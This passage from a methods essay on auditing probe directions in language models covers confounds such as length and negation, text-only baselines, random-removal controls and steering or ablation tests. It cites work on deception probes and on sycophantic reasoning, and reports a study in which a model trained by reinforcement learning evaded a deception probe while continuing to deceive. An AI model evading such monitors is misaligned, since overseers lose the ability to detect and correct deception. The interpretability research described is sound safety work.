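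Klein also measured nuisance dependence without any edits. Among texts with the same concept label, Klein computed the score's AUROC for separating texts with the nuisance from those without it, then took its distance from .5. The closest equivalent in the constructed example is the nuisances' partial correlation with the score at a fixed concept rating, which is √(.093 / .640) = .38 for length and formatting together.

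This check takes less work than editing, but it can confuse the effect of negation with the effect of stronger sentiment. Reviews labeled "negative" differ in how negative they are, and those with words like "not" may be harsher. If so, a score that accurately tracks sentiment would appear to depend on negation. Comparing a text with its edited version avoids this problem as long as the edit leaves the sentiment unchanged. Two language models judged 12% and 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits to be faulty, often because the edit had altered the opinion.

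The two measures also led to different choices of score. Klein selected one score on development texts in four ways and then measured its sensitivity to edits of new texts (Qwen / Gemma):

| Concept and nuisance | Highest AUROC | Least dependence at fixed concept | Best where concept and nuisance disagree | Same, including erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | .69 / .41 | .50 / .27 | .54 / .26 | .34 / .11 |
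| Occupation, gender | .22 / .24 | .09 / .12 | .13 / .14 | .03 / .02 |
| Sentiment, negation | .04 / .04 | .07 / .06 | .04 / .03 | .00 / .00 |
| Sentiment, first person | .17 / .10 | .11 / .08 | .11 / .08 | .07 / .04 |

The check at a fixed concept was limited to scores whose AUROC was within .01 of the best. It reduced sensitivity where the usual choice was sensitive, but slightly increased it for negation. The "erased" probes were trained on activations with the nuisance's average difference removed, and choosing among them by accuracy on conflicting texts reduced sensitivity in every case. AUROC fell by no more than .007 on average. Checking dependence at a fixed concept therefore seems a sensible first screen, with edits as the stronger test.

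Some nuisances are hard to edit in isolation. In a test on toxic comments, Klein replaced mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people with other groups, and the language-model judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other. Changing the group often changes what the comment claims, for example in a sentence about discrimination. Checking at a fixed concept and testing on conflicting texts both still work in such cases. After correlated training, even the most accurate toxicity scores were usually higher for harmless comments about these groups than for toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

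Klein limits the claim to the nuisances named in the study. A score unaffected by food may still vary with length. The judges that screened the edits agreed only poorly to moderately with each other, but human labels confirmed 94% of the accepted edits on the restaurant reviews.

### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline, such as Noël's word-count classifier, predicts the concept label from the words alone. If it does as well as the direction score, the direction's accuracy is weak evidence that the activations contain anything beyond wording.

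In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) compared probes with such baselines on four reasoning models. The probes had to recognize sentences that committed a model to a wrong answer suggested by the user. To find these sentences, Duszenko regenerated the rest of the reasoning 20 times from just before and just after each sentence and compared how often the final answer was correct. One baseline checked for the word "user", and the other was a classifier that weighted words by how distinctive they were (TF-IDF). The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes.

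| Model | Probe | TF-IDF | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | 56.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | 53.3% |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | 50.3% |

The probe has a clear advantage only on the Llama model. A single keyword is too weak a test to support Duszenko's conclusion, drawn from the keyword results, that vocabulary alone is not a confound. The TF-IDF classifier reached 72% to 77% on every model. Duszenko suggests that Falcon keeps the relevant information in components that the probe did not read. That is possible, but the probe also failed to recover information that was available in the words.

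Even the probe's advantage on Llama needs cautious interpretation. The sentences came from a few hundred conversations, so if sentences from the same conversation appeared in both training and test folds, the probe could have succeeded partly by using features specific to that conversation. The probe's layer was also selected as the best of several, while the baseline involved no such selection.

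A fair baseline must receive the same text as the model. Kumar reports that the deception probe on the largest Gemma model beat a text-only classifier by .522 in AUROC, which puts the classifier at about chance. The system prompt determined the label, so a classifier given the prompt would have been almost perfect. The baseline apparently did not receive the prompt, although the activations carry information about it.

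Word counts are also a weak baseline when texts express the concept in varied words. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it, and averaged the vectors of the words in each text. Barenholtz applied this method to an earlier study that had found a difference-of-means direction for pain in 25 language models. On held-out sentences, keyword counts separated pain from control sentences with an AUROC of .73, compared with .85 to .88 for static embeddings and .91 to 1.00 for the language models.

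The language models had a clearer advantage when the control sentences described intense positive experiences. The static direction separated these from pain with an AUROC of only .66 to .71, whereas the earlier study reported separation in every model. An auditor can learn more from a hard comparison like this than from the overall AUROC, because it shows what the activations add.

A strong baseline doesn't prove that a direction detects only words. Sentiment, for instance, is expressed largely through wording, so a good sentiment direction and a good word classifier should agree. In that case, adding the baseline's prediction to the regression as a nuisance would be a mistake, because the baseline learned to predict the concept label and serves as a proxy for it.

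### Random-removal controls

Removing nuisance information from activations can reduce a probe's accuracy because it removes a lot of variance. A random-removal control checks for this by removing the same amount of variance along random directions. Barenholtz applied this control in an analysis of Llama 2 7B, where a probe can predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The analysis used a linear map from static embeddings to activations to identify the part of the activations that word associations could explain. Removing that part, which was at most a third of the variance, lowered the probe's R² from .88 to between .27 and .39. Removing the same share along random directions hardly changed the R².

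Barenholtz also repeated the removal after assigning the embeddings to the wrong places, and the R² again hardly changed. This control rules out another explanation, that fitting the map could damage the activations regardless of which embeddings it used.

The same analysis shows that the amount of variance removed is a poor guide to the effect on a probe. Country membership accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the activation variance for places, while century of death accounted for less than 4% for historical figures. Removing either one reduced the corresponding probe's R² to .01 or less.

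After country information was removed, the probe could still order places within a country, with correlations of .55 for latitude and .53 for longitude. Removing the remaining static information lowered these to .46 and .39. A random removal of the same size lowered them only to .54 and .52, so the modest drop from the first removal can be attributed to the static information.

For a fixed direction score, the auditor can shuffle the rows of the nuisance table and rerun the regression to estimate how much variance the nuisances would explain by chance. Shuffling keeps the correlations among the nuisances but breaks their link with the scores. With ten covariates and 40 texts, shuffled nuisances explain .26 of the variance on average, so if the real ones explain .30, most of that could be chance. Shuffling whole groups of prompts preserves the dependence within groups.

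These controls cannot help when removal has little or no effect. If adjustment lowers the AUROC only from .999 to .995, the auditor also needs to try a removal that should lower it substantially, such as taking out the difference between the class means. Otherwise it isn't clear that the test could have detected an effect.

### "The model uses this direction"

A regression compares existing scores and labels. It cannot establish that the model's behaviour depends on the direction, because the model might represent the concept there without using it. Klein makes the same point about nuisance-only edits, which show what a score tracks in the text but not what the model computes with it.

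Testing whether the model uses a direction requires changing its activations while it runs. Steering tests whether adding a multiple of the direction is enough to change the behaviour. Ablation erases the direction from the activations, which sets every score to zero, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. The results can differ from what the probe's accuracy suggests. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering along the realization direction barely changed the model's choices.

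Kumar cites a related result from a study in which researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning to evade a deception probe. The probe's score fell to chance while the deceptive outputs continued. The model could therefore produce those outputs without the original signal, although a new probe might have found deception along another direction.

Nuisances complicate interventions too. Suppose c and ℓ are perpendicular unit vectors for honesty and length, and the honest prompts exceed the dishonest ones on average by one unit of honesty and two units of length. The difference of means is c + 2ℓ, which normalizes to 0.447c + 0.894ℓ. Steering along this direction adds twice as much length as honesty. If the model then writes longer answers and judges rate longer answers as more honest, the experiment will appear to confirm that the direction represents honesty.

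Ablating this direction turns c into .8c − .4ℓ, so 80% of the honesty component survives. An auditor who saw no change in honesty might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its honesty representation. An auditor who did see a change might wrongly conclude that the model uses it, since ablation could change the behaviour by disturbing length. Later layers may also rebuild what ablation removed.

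An intervention therefore needs its own nuisance audit. The auditor should steer with both the direction and its negative, compare the results with those from random vectors of the same norm, and measure output length and fluency along with the behaviour. For ablation, the random control should remove as much variance as the original direction does, because ablating a unit direction with a large score variance removes far more variance than ablating a typical random one.

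### The minimum an audit should report

The most useful thing to publish is the table of correlations among the score, the concept and the nuisances, along with the number of texts and groups. Readers can then recompute every linear result under any order of entry or grouping. The other basic figures fit in a short table. These are for 400 independent held-out texts with exactly the correlations in the constructed example:

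| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw correlation of score and concept | .60 (95% interval .53 to .66) |
| Partial correlation given length and formatting | .45 (.37 to .53) |
| Variance explained by length and formatting without the concept | .3125 |
| Unique to the concept / unique to the nuisances / shared / unexplained | .141 / .093 / .219 / .547 |
| Variance inflation factor of the concept | 1.33 |
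| Robustness value for the estimate / for its significance | 39% / 33% |
| Average score change under nuisance-only edits | has to be measured |

The audit report should state which texts were used to build the direction, which to choose the layer, and which to produce these figures. It should name every nuisance the auditor considered, including those left out, and say how each was measured, what shape of effect the regression allowed, and whether it is likely to be a cause or a consequence of the concept. If the prompts are grouped, the confidence intervals should come from resampling whole groups.

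An audit that claims the direction measures a concept should also report the results of nuisance-only edits, with placebo edits for comparison. If edits aren't possible, it can use texts in which the concept and the nuisance disagree. It should also report the accuracy of a text-only baseline on the same texts and folds. If the auditor removed anything from the activations, the audit should report the effect of removing an equal amount of variance at random alongside the result. Without steering or ablation experiments, it should describe the direction's score as associated with the concept and not claim that the model uses the direction.
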